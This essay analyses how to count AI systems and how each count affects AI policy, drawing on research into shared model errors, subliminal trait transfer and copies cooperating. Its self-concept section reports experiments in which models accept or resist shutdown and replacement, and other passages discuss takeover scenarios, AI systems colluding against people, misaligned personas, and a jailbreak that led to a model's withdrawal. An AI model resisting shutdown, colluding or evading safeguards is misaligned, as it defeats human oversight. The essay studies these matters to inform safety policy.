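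Counting AI systems is no easier. In *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (2026), Farrell Pearson complains that neither Milei nor his critics specify what counts as one AI agent. She imagines an assistant called Spot, which its owner copies for her sister. The owner's Spot then moves to a newer model, while the sister's copy keeps the old model but gets new instructions. Both remember the owner, and thousands of other assistants use the same models. Under the Argentine draft, this puzzle doesn't affect damages, because a victim can claim against the company without knowing how many agents it runs. It does matter if the law relies on an agent to fear bankruptcy, because that fear requires thick identity.

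The proposal is also a small real-world test of version 1c, in which countries loosen their rules to attract automated firms. Milei promised AI companies "the most attractive legal and fiscal environment", and the bill would stop public registries from adding restrictions. But critics have had some effect. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that in August the government decided to amend the bill, mainly the part on automated companies, while the Senate was considering it. A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, also covers automated companies but includes human responsibility in its title, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*.

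In late September the government's proposal was still a bill, and experts warned that it would turn the country into a "laboratory of artificial impunity", as ABC Color reported in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). The competition between countries that Critch described has begun in a modest way, but so has the opposition. Argentina's legislators can still change the rules because the economy does not yet depend on automated companies. In Critch's story, people try to shut the web down only after the economy has come to depend on it.

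## Do copies and related models behave as one system?

If every firm in a production web rented the same model, the family rule would count one AI system and the instance rule would count thousands. Each count is correct by its own rule, but the two lead to different predictions about what the firms' AI will do. Researchers have begun to test such predictions by checking whether models make the same mistakes, acquire one another's traits and cooperate with their own copies. The results could favour any of the counting rules.

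| Rule | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Instance | Copies with different contexts behave hardly more alike than unrelated models do |
| Weights | Copies behave alike in different contexts, but a fine-tuned version behaves differently |
| Family | Fine-tuned relatives behave alike, but models from separate pretraining runs do not |
| Responsibility | One owner's AI systems behave alike even if they run on unrelated models |
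| Aims | Systems with the same goal help each other even if their models are unrelated, and copies with different goals do not |

The responsibility rule could still be justified without such a result, because the main argument for it is that courts and governments need a party to hold accountable. None of the experiments described here varied who owned the models, so their results are mainly relevant to the other four rules.

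### The effective number of independent systems

Two models are rarely identical or completely independent, so it helps to have a measure for the cases in between. Suppose we record a 1 whenever an AI system makes a mistake and a 0 whenever it does not. There are *n* systems, each with variance σ², and the average correlation between two of them is *r*. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent systems would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting these equal gives the *effective number* of independent systems:

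*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The effective number of independent systems is *n* when the correlation *r* is 0, and one when *r* is 1. If *r* is 0.5, ten systems are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent systems. A thousand are equivalent to about 2.0, because the effective number approaches 1/*r* as *n* grows.

In the earlier market of Ash, Birch and Cedar, two instances always share a fault if they belong to the same family and are independent otherwise. The average correlation over all pairs is about 0.38, so the thousand instances are equivalent to about 2.6 independent systems. The number is below three because half the market runs on Ash.

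The formula is only an illustration, because no single *r* describes a pair of models. Two models may be alike in one behaviour and unlike in another, as the title of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) suggests. The effective number also can't be used to identify which systems belong together. Ten systems have an effective number of two if they form two blocs of five identical systems, or if every pair has a correlation of about 0.44 and there are no blocs.

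### Shared mistakes across developers

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. Each model answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as a mistake if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' mistakes was 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.2. Adding more models of this kind could not raise that number above about 2.6. The comparison figure for human annotators was 5.8.

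All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one. A majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of questions, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8 per cent. Independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent. Two further sets of questions gave effective numbers of 2.4 and 2.5. Counting nine sets of weights or seven developers is therefore far too high for predicting these mistakes.

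The pattern also appears in much larger samples. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

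Common origin explains some of this. In the larger set, agreement was about 7 points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture, though models that share an architecture may not share a pretraining run. In the smaller set, sharing a company added only 2 points. Accuracy made a larger difference there, with agreement about 13 points higher between two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average than between two average models. So two accurate models from rival companies can agree more than an accurate and an inaccurate model from the same company.

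*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions, so simple agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance and accounts for how confident each model is.

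Errors in the answer key could account for part of the trend. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will tend to give the same true answer and be marked wrong. But such errors can't easily explain another of Goel and colleagues' results, that models judging other models gave higher marks to those that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, even though the Llama model had scored 51 per cent on a test with known answers and the smaller Qwen model only 41.

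Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on job applicants. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank the candidates, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. By this measure, the 20 firms were equivalent to between five and six independent ones. Some of the overlap in rejections is harmless, since firms filling the same job should agree about which applicants are unsuitable.

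These studies gave every model the same questions. A high correlation on shared questions means that many of the bank's copies would probably fail together if the same difficult request reached all of them. But each copy deals with a different customer, so the correlation does not mean that many will fail at the same moment. The results also suggest that the family rule counts too many systems when the concern is shared mistakes, which fits Hubinger's expectation that developers who imitate one another will build similar systems.

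### Traits that pass between related models

Some traits pass much more easily between models in the same family. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" by training on text unrelated to that trait. In the basic experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell the teacher that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes begins to name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and a Qwen model, but not when teacher and student had started training from different random weights.

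Abilities can pass in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to count the letters in words with 97.6 per cent accuracy. They then trained a student, a fresh copy of the original model, only on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 points when the researchers trained only the attention weights in both models. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent after the same kind of training, against 9.3 per cent for a control.

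*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it produces, in a way that depends on accidental details of its internal structure. On this account, only a student with the same structure can link the altered numbers back to the preference.

Later experiments show that the limit is not absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common. The table gives the share of students that came to favour the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal among those students.

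| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the 14 per cent in the last row is well above chance. Under the family rule, only the models in the first row belong to the same family, because all the others come from separate pretraining runs. The rule therefore separates the strongest case from the rest, but it does not reflect the greater similarity between families that began with the same random weights. Tang and colleagues also found that a trait could pass much more strongly from one model to another than in the other direction. Trait transfer is therefore not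 symmetric, so it cannot serve as a counting rule without changes.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Tang and colleagues produced the effect without LoRA, but in a model with 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

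Subliminal learning also requires someone to train one model on another's output, so the bank's thousand copies do not acquire each other's traits while they run. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how a fault could spread through a model family as developers build new versions than about whether existing copies act together.

### Playing against copies

Hubinger predicted that similar AI systems would coordinate easily. One test of this is the prisoner's dilemma. It has the same structure as the earlier game, in which two boards each decide whether to keep meeting their automated chief executives (cooperate) or drop the meetings (defect).

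In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round. When told nothing about similarity, eight of the nine almost always defected. The researchers then told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its highest rate of cooperation, 70 per cent, when the stated similarity was 80 per cent, but it never cooperated at 100 per cent.

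In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation by self-interest. With the payoffs from the boards' game, if a player thinks the other will copy its choice with probability *b* and otherwise defect, cooperating is worth 3*b* on average and defecting is worth 1. Cooperating is then better if *b* is above one third. A few models instead assumed that a player who did not copy them would do the opposite. In that case defecting is worth *b* + 4(1 − *b*) on average, and cooperating is better only if *b* is above two thirds.

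This reasoning is controversial, because choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the other player to cooperate. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's decision as outside its control, and so defected. Two copies of it would both defect and do worse than if both had cooperated, so a correlation of 1 between two systems doesn't show that they will work together.

The similarity scores in this experiment were invented, so the results show how models respond to being told they are alike. In a later test, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random noise. Kundu and colleagues also cite a study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other to reason as it did, rather than on whether the two were the same model. If this holds more widely, unrelated models with that expectation could cooperate, and copies without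 it might not.

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested whether copies of a model behave differently when told they are playing against themselves. Four copies of one model played 20 rounds of a game in which each could keep its points or put them into a shared pool. The researchers told some groups that they were playing against themselves and others only that they were playing against other AI agents. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to prioritise collective welfare gave up to about 2.5 more points out of ten when told they were playing against themselves. Copies of Llama 4 instructed to be selfish gave less when told this, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. The game and the weights were the same in both conditions, so what the copies were told about each other sometimes changed how much they gave, but not always in the same direction.

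Some tasks require copies to do different things, as with the two identical taxis that earn most by splitting up. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single-round games against copies of themselves. The models were told that they were facing the same model, but they could not communicate with it. A score of 1 is the best possible joint result, 0 is the result standard game theory predicts for players who cannot coordinate, and −1 is the worst possible result.

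Copies generally did well when they had to make the same choice. When they had to choose differently, several open models scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to pick the same option. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 on these games, so copies do not always have this problem. In many games between teams of two or three copies, most of the open models did worse than the baseline, particularly when each copy had three options instead of two. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost, so it is unclear whether stronger models would have the same difficulty.

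These results favour the instance rule for tasks that require dividing work without communicating. If a team of copies behaved as one system, we would expect it to divide the work sensibly, but most of these teams did not.

### What a model counts as itself

Whether a copy cooperates may also depend on what it identifies as. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas et al., 2026) distinguishes six coherent identities, which Loi (2026) lists in *This Is So Claude!* as the weights, the running instance, a collective, a lineage of models, a character, and a system that includes the model's surroundings and tools. Douglas and colleagues test whether models can adopt each identity and whether doing so affects their behaviour. Loi points out that a boundary does not become real because a model adopts it. A follow-up experiment, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, added a self-contradictory version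 of each identity and reported that these can be stable too.

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested how a model's self-concept affects its behaviour. They fine-tuned a separate version of each of five open models on each of five identities, using 1,200 short dialogues per identity. The dialogues defined what "I" refers to and when it ends, for example that the model is its weight file, but included no wishes or plans. Hao and Ho then described an identical copy running elsewhere and asked each version whether that copy was itself. In another scenario, they proposed shutting the model down and giving its work either to an identical copy or to an unrelated model. The figures are averages over the five models.

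| What the model learned to call "I" | Says the copy is itself | Accepts replacement by the copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added identity | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| The running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The 39 per cent figure for the family identity is low partly because many of these models replied that they and the copy belonged to one larger self, an answer Hao and Ho recorded as a "no".

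These identities closely resemble the counting rules, and the models' choices largely followed the identity they had learned. A model that identified with its weights was willing to stop running if the same weights survived elsewhere, but one that identified with its running process was not. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights would therefore reassure the first model much more than the second. Identity also affected how often the models approved of being copied. When Hao and Ho proposed another copy with no practical benefit, the original models approved 15 per cent of the time, compared with 42 to 53 per cent for those that identified with their weights, family, goal or preferences.

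The rule that best predicts whether a model will stand aside for its copy may depend on 1,200 short training dialogues, which a developer could change without changing who runs the model or for what purpose. The evidence is limited because the models only chose between options in imaginary situations. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

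### One set of weights, several characters

The weights rule and the family rule are least reliable when copies adopt different characters. Researchers can partly trace these characters to a model's internal activity. As Loi describes the method, they prompt a model to show a trait, such as flattery, and then its opposite, and compare the internal activity. The difference is a direction called a *persona vector*. Activity along this direction helps to predict whether the model is about to flatter the user, and researchers can shift that activity to strengthen or weaken the trait.

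Beckmann and Butlin connect this to the models that became malicious after learning to write insecure code. They interpret the change as a shift to a broadly coherent "evil" persona that the same network can support, though they regard the evidence for separate, stable personas as preliminary. If that evidence holds up, the mix of personas matters more than the number of copies. If the bank's copies behave identically when they share a persona and independently when they don't, the effective number is 1.2 when 900 copies have one persona and 100 have another, and 2 when 500 have each. The weights rule gives 1 in both cases.

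Developers try to prevent such differences by training a consistent character, but the training does not always carry over to new situations. Researchers at Anthropic trained Claude on examples close to a test of harmful behaviour, which improved its behaviour on that test but not on separate audits. Other training material improved behaviour more broadly, including documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, stories about AI systems behaving admirably, and conversations in which Claude advises people on ethical problems. The correlation between two copies doing different jobs may therefore depend on how their developer trained them, even though they have the same weights. If the training was narrow, one copy's good behaviour in a tested job is weak evidence of how another will behave in an untested one.

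## Which policy conclusions change with the count

A policy can fail because it acts on one unit while the danger depends on another. A lawsuit targets a company, a treaty binds states, and a safety test usually examines a few copies of a model in a few jobs. Millions of copies may then do other jobs. Relying on the test is reasonable if the copies behave as one system, but much less so if each copy's behaviour depends on its context.

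### Testing or withdrawing a model

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the government's new powers as a licensing system in practice. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government apparently acted because Amazon reported a *jailbreak*, a technique that makes a model ignore its safeguards. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because the government had no formal test or agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous to release.

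Withdrawing a model is a good response to a fault that its copies share. A jailbreak that works on one copy will usually work on the others, and withdrawal removes every copy at once. It would also be the quickest way to interrupt the takeover in Karnofsky's scenario while one lab runs every copy on its own computers.

The number of systems that the order removed is open to dispute. The Brennan Center (2026) says that one of the models, Claude Fable 5, is the public version of Claude Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 was the other model and both run on the same weights, the two removed products count as one AI system under the weights rule. The Brennan Center also describes the order as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, so the order formally restricted certain principals, although its practical effect was to remove the model.

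Withdrawing a model works only when the danger depends on that one model. It stops a production web if every firm in the web rents the same model, but firms that use three unrelated model families can switch to the other two within days when one is withdrawn.

The weights rule also fails when the developer no longer controls the copies, because the number of parties who control them then matters more than the number of models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the US framework for testing advanced AI leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two open models from China. If a thousand firms have downloaded Kimi K3, the rule still counts one AI system, but a government would have to find all thousand and persuade them to switch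 it off.

Testing before release has a similar strength and weakness. In the earlier example, the bank's model misbehaved in one conversation in a hundred. A tester who tried 300 independent conversations would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault, whether the bank planned to run ten copies or ten million. But the tester would miss the fault if it were triggered by a future date.

In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a testing framework (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Developers would give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework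 is voluntary in name only.

Any such framework has to specify when a changed model counts as a new one. If a developer adjusts its model every week and each version needs a thirty-day test, four or five tests will be under way at any time. If one test covers the whole family, a developer could pass it and then fine-tune the model into something dangerous. Regulators could require a new test only for changes that seem likely to affect safety, but they might well have exempted the training on insecure code that made GPT-4o malicious, since it concerned only programming.

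Withdrawing a model also does more harm as people come to depend on it. In Part II of Christiano's story, society cannot recover if many automated systems fail together. A government that suddenly withdrew a model that hospitals, banks and power companies relied on would itself cause such a failure. Withdrawal is therefore much more useful early in the story than late, even if the count never changes.

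### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies with roughly an employee's access, a general slowing of progress, and a "speed limit" on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models improve the next generation of AI models. The evaluators examine a company, while most of the tests examine a model.

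The speed limit is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has itself promised to try a 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

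The proposal targets the part of *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain uses each Agent to build its successor. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how much time the proposal would gain.

| Milestone | Source | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
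| AI fully automates AI research | Lifland | 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

Both sets of estimates come from models by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement only weakly confirms them. Lifland stresses that the figures are medians of wide distributions. The medians still fall well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped slower progress could provide. The gain is small because researchers can keep using the best model they have already deployed, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

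Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, ridicules the promise of a 14-day wait. He assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would delay progress by 84 days in total, and only if research stopped completely during each one.

The delay depends on how people count models. Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which is close to the weights rule. If only a new pretraining run triggered a wait, a developer could keep improving an existing family through further training without waiting. Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which is Agent-3 with much more training, would not trigger a wait.

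Amodei's condition that a model be "significantly" more capable has a similar gap. Suppose a wait applies whenever a model scores at least 10 per cent higher than the last one on some measure of ability. Five successive improvements of 9 per cent would then raise the score by 54 per cent without triggering a wait. A regulator could close the gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

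A wait that begins with a new family of AI systems can also gain little time. Lifland considered postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued. In the model, this delayed dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The number of developers also matters. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in October, so a 60-day wait by OpenBrain alone could use up its entire lead. The committee that voted to keep using Agent-4 would probably have rejected the wait for the same reason. A waiting period would not directly interrupt the production web either, because firms can replace their managers with AI that already exists. But it would give people more time to respond, which Christiano thought would make the gradual stories less frightening.

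### Slowing every developer together

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) called for developers to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

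OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI labs would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

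These proposals act on the principals, so they also affect the competition that drives several of the stories. If every company in a production web keeps holding board meetings, none loses business by doing so. If both countries slow down in Christiano's 2021 story, neither becomes militarily irrelevant. This holds whether the parties run one model family or ten, and whether each runs a thousand copies or a million.

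How regulators write the limit still matters. Lifland prefers capping the computing power that developers use for AI research to blocking individual models that reach certain abilities. A developer cannot avoid a cap by dividing one model into ten, or by running fewer, larger copies. But if each company has its own cap, an owner could double the allowance by splitting one company into two, so the regulator would have to count companies with the same controlling owner as one.

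Critics say joint rules protect the companies already in the lead. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led people to accuse it of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

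The objection has some merit because many safety costs are fixed. If testing a model costs $10 million, a company with 100 million customers pays ten cents per customer, while a company with 100,000 customers pays $100. Small developers may give up or rent a large company's model, which would reduce the number of model families. A rule that slows everyone could therefore undermine the separate policy of keeping several developers.

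A limit on ability could also shrink the incumbents' lead, because slower companies can catch up if the leading ones must stop at the same level until they have better safeguards. The rule then protects incumbents only if compliance costs drive competitors out faster than the limit lets them catch up. Regulators could reduce the number of competitors driven out by paying for the tests or exempting developers whose models are far below the limit.

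The hardest requirement is that everyone takes part. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He favours coordinating with China on safety while controlling exports to it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a deal, resuming only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

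Their disagreement is partly about how many parties have to slow down. If only American companies matter, one government can set the pace. If China's companies matter too, at least two governments must agree, and the flash war shows that using the same model wouldn't be enough to keep either of them safe. Slowing down also gets harder once AI systems operate without a principal, as in Critch's story of the DAOs, because nobody can sign an agreement on behalf of the systems that already exist, though developers can still agree not to build more.

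### Keeping several independent developers

A government might instead try to keep several developers in business so that no one AI becomes dominant. OpenAI argues that commercial competition helps prevent concentration of power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the fullest argument that several AIs would be safer than one. In their thought experiment, each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, so ten independent systems are far more likely than ten copies of one system to include at least one that is aligned.

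One aligned system might not be enough to protect people, so the table gives the chance of reaching various minimum numbers of aligned systems. The middle column is for ten systems from three families, as in the earlier market, with five copies of Ash, three of Birch and two of Cedar.

| Aligned systems needed, out of ten | Ten independent systems | Three families (5, 3 and 2 copies) | Ten copies of one model |
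|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 27% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 27% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 11% | 10% |

Independence is a great advantage if one aligned system can protect people, but a disadvantage if people need three or more. The expected number of aligned systems is one in every column. Independent systems usually yield a number close to that average, while identical copies are usually all hostile but occasionally all friendly. The case for independent developers therefore requires that a small number of aligned systems be enough to protect people, as well as that the systems' faults be independent.

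Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a reason to think the threshold could be low. Small states often influence larger ones by joining coalitions, and people might do the same even if most of the AIs did not share their values. For this to work, people or the AIs on their side must have something a coalition wants, and the hostile AIs must disagree with one another. Karnofsky's reply to the balance-of-power argument explains the second condition, which is that AIs do not check one another's power if they all coordinate against people.

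Faults may not be independent either. If ten developers' systems had an effective number of only two, the chance that at least one was aligned would be roughly 19 per cent instead of 65. Kohli's effective number of 2.2 for nine models suggests that this much correlation is possible, but it was based on mistakes about the meaning of sentences, and misaligned goals might be more or less correlated than those mistakes.

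Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also explain how a larger number of AIs could discourage attacks. An AI that wants to be the only survivor must defeat every rival before any of them has a defence. It has to divide its resources among the attacks, and the plan fails if any one attack fails. If it does not know whether it is ahead, it also has to consider that another AI may attack first, which makes defence more attractive. Having more developers also tends to narrow the gap between the leading AI and the next.

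The gap between the first and second AIs can decide whether the second survives, so Anthropic's 14-day wait could matter here even though it would delay superintelligence by only a few weeks. Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3 and the second AI is 35 days behind. The first AI can attack on day 30, but the second's defence is not ready until day 38. If only the leader loses 14 days by waiting, the gap shrinks to 21 days and the defence is ready on day 24, before the attack. If every developer loses 14 days, the gap remains 35 days. A wait by the leader alone might therefore do more to preserve several AIs than the same wait by everyone, although it would do less to slow the race.

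Answering an objection in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed that people could understand AI systems more easily if they deployed fewer of them and put more human work into each deployment. Deployments are closer to instances than to model families. But research on a model's weights applies to all its copies, so researchers need to spread their efforts mainly when there are more families.

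A simple example compares this drawback with the benefit of independence. Suppose each model has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned from the start, each researcher has an independent 2 per cent chance of finding the fault in a misaligned model, and finding the fault is enough to fix it. A hundred researchers can all study one model, or they can split into ten teams of ten, each studying a different model.

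| How the researchers work | Chance that each model ends up aligned | Chance that at least one is aligned | Chance that at least half are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All study one model | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Ten teams study ten models | 26% | 95% | About 10% |

Ten models are slightly safer than one if a single aligned model is enough, but one well-understood model is far safer if half the models must be aligned. These figures depend on made-up chances of success, and ten companies would probably employ more safety researchers than one. Still, the figures show that Christiano's point can outweigh the benefit of independence, even without assuming that the models' faults are correlated.

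In the same talk, Christiano said that a single badly behaved AI generally wouldn't be a problem in a world full of AI, because other systems would oppose it or warn people. He worried that all of them might begin to misbehave together once a takeover became possible. He compared this to a revolt with two stable states, where the AIs either all behave because each expects the others to crush a rebel, or all rebel because each expects the others to join in. A war or another shock could move the systems from one state to the other without changing their number.

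The policy can also fail because the wrong institution does the counting. A competition authority normally counts firms, so five independent companies might satisfy it even if they all rented the same model. To get the protection that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe, the authority would have to find out who trained the models and whether they were likely to share faults. But keeping five separate developers would add competitive pressure to the production web and make an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

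Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he considers even the best practices woefully inadequate. As good practices spread between developers, their models may also become more alike. This is welcome if the practices work, but a mistake in a popular safety method could then affect every developer at once.

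### Assigning liability and identifiers

Liability falls on the responsible party, so it does not require counting copies of an AI system. According to Constantin, Sacks argues that product liability should discipline AI companies in place of official approval. Strict liability rules start in the European Union on 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a victim does not have to prove that the maker of a harmful product was careless.

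Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. He proposes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, that responsibility should follow fault, and that obeying AI laws should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own, because the incentives don't match the size of the danger.

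Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected payment is only $10 billion. If it put the dangerous work in a subsidiary with $10 billion in assets, the expected payment could fall to $100 million. This would change the number of legal parties but not the copies or the weights.

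Liability can still interrupt several scenarios in their early stages. In Part II of *What failure looks like*, an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, which would be harder if a known owner had to repay them. A police force that hid complaints might face lawsuits while courts could still find out what had happened, but victims cannot prove their case once people can no longer tell true reports from false ones.

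The production web is a difficult case for a fault-based rule. A thousand firms might each take reasonable care while using up a small share of the drinking water. A court could then find serious harm but no careless firm. Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but someone would still have to divide the damage among the firms and enforce the judgment against companies that people depended on for food.

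Identifiers help courts find the responsible party, but how well they do so also depends on the unit they are assigned to. Arbel and colleagues note that the model Kimi K2.5 can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. If each agent needs its own identifier, one task may need 101 identifiers, most of which will soon refer to agents that no longer exist. If all copies of a model share an identifier, an investigator learns which model caused the damage but not whose copy it was. An identifier for the owner provides thin identity, which is enough for the victim to sue.

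Penalising an AI directly requires thick identity, which means identifying AIs as units that each have coherent aims. This part of the remedy therefore fails when the law counts AIs by owner or by weights, but agents with the same owner or weights have different aims.

### The remedies under each counting rule

The table sorts the remedies by counting rule, which the original proposals did not do. For each rule, it lists the conditions under which the remedy still works if the rule counts many units instead of one. Slowing all developers together needs the widest agreement, but it is the only remedy that works under every count, because it limits the whole activity rather than one part of it.

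| Remedy | Many copies | Many model families | Many responsible parties | Many separate aims | Holds under every count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test or withdraw a model | Works, though tests can miss faults that depend on context | Works only on the families it covers | Withdrawal works only if the developer can switch off everybody's copies | Withdrawal works, but tests may miss some aims | No |
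| Delay a stronger model's use in research | Works | Works only if further training can trigger a wait, as well as a new family | Works only if every leading developer waits | Works | No |
| Slow all developers together | Works | Works | Works if all of them take part | Works | **Yes, if all developers take part** |
| Keep several independent developers | Copies alone do not help | Helps if faults are independent and a few aligned systems are enough | Does not help if the developers' models share faults | Helps only if the AIs do not unite against people | No |
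| Assign liability and identifiers | Works if each copy has a known owner | Works | Works only if courts can divide the blame | Owners can still pay, but penalties for AI must reach the right agent | No |
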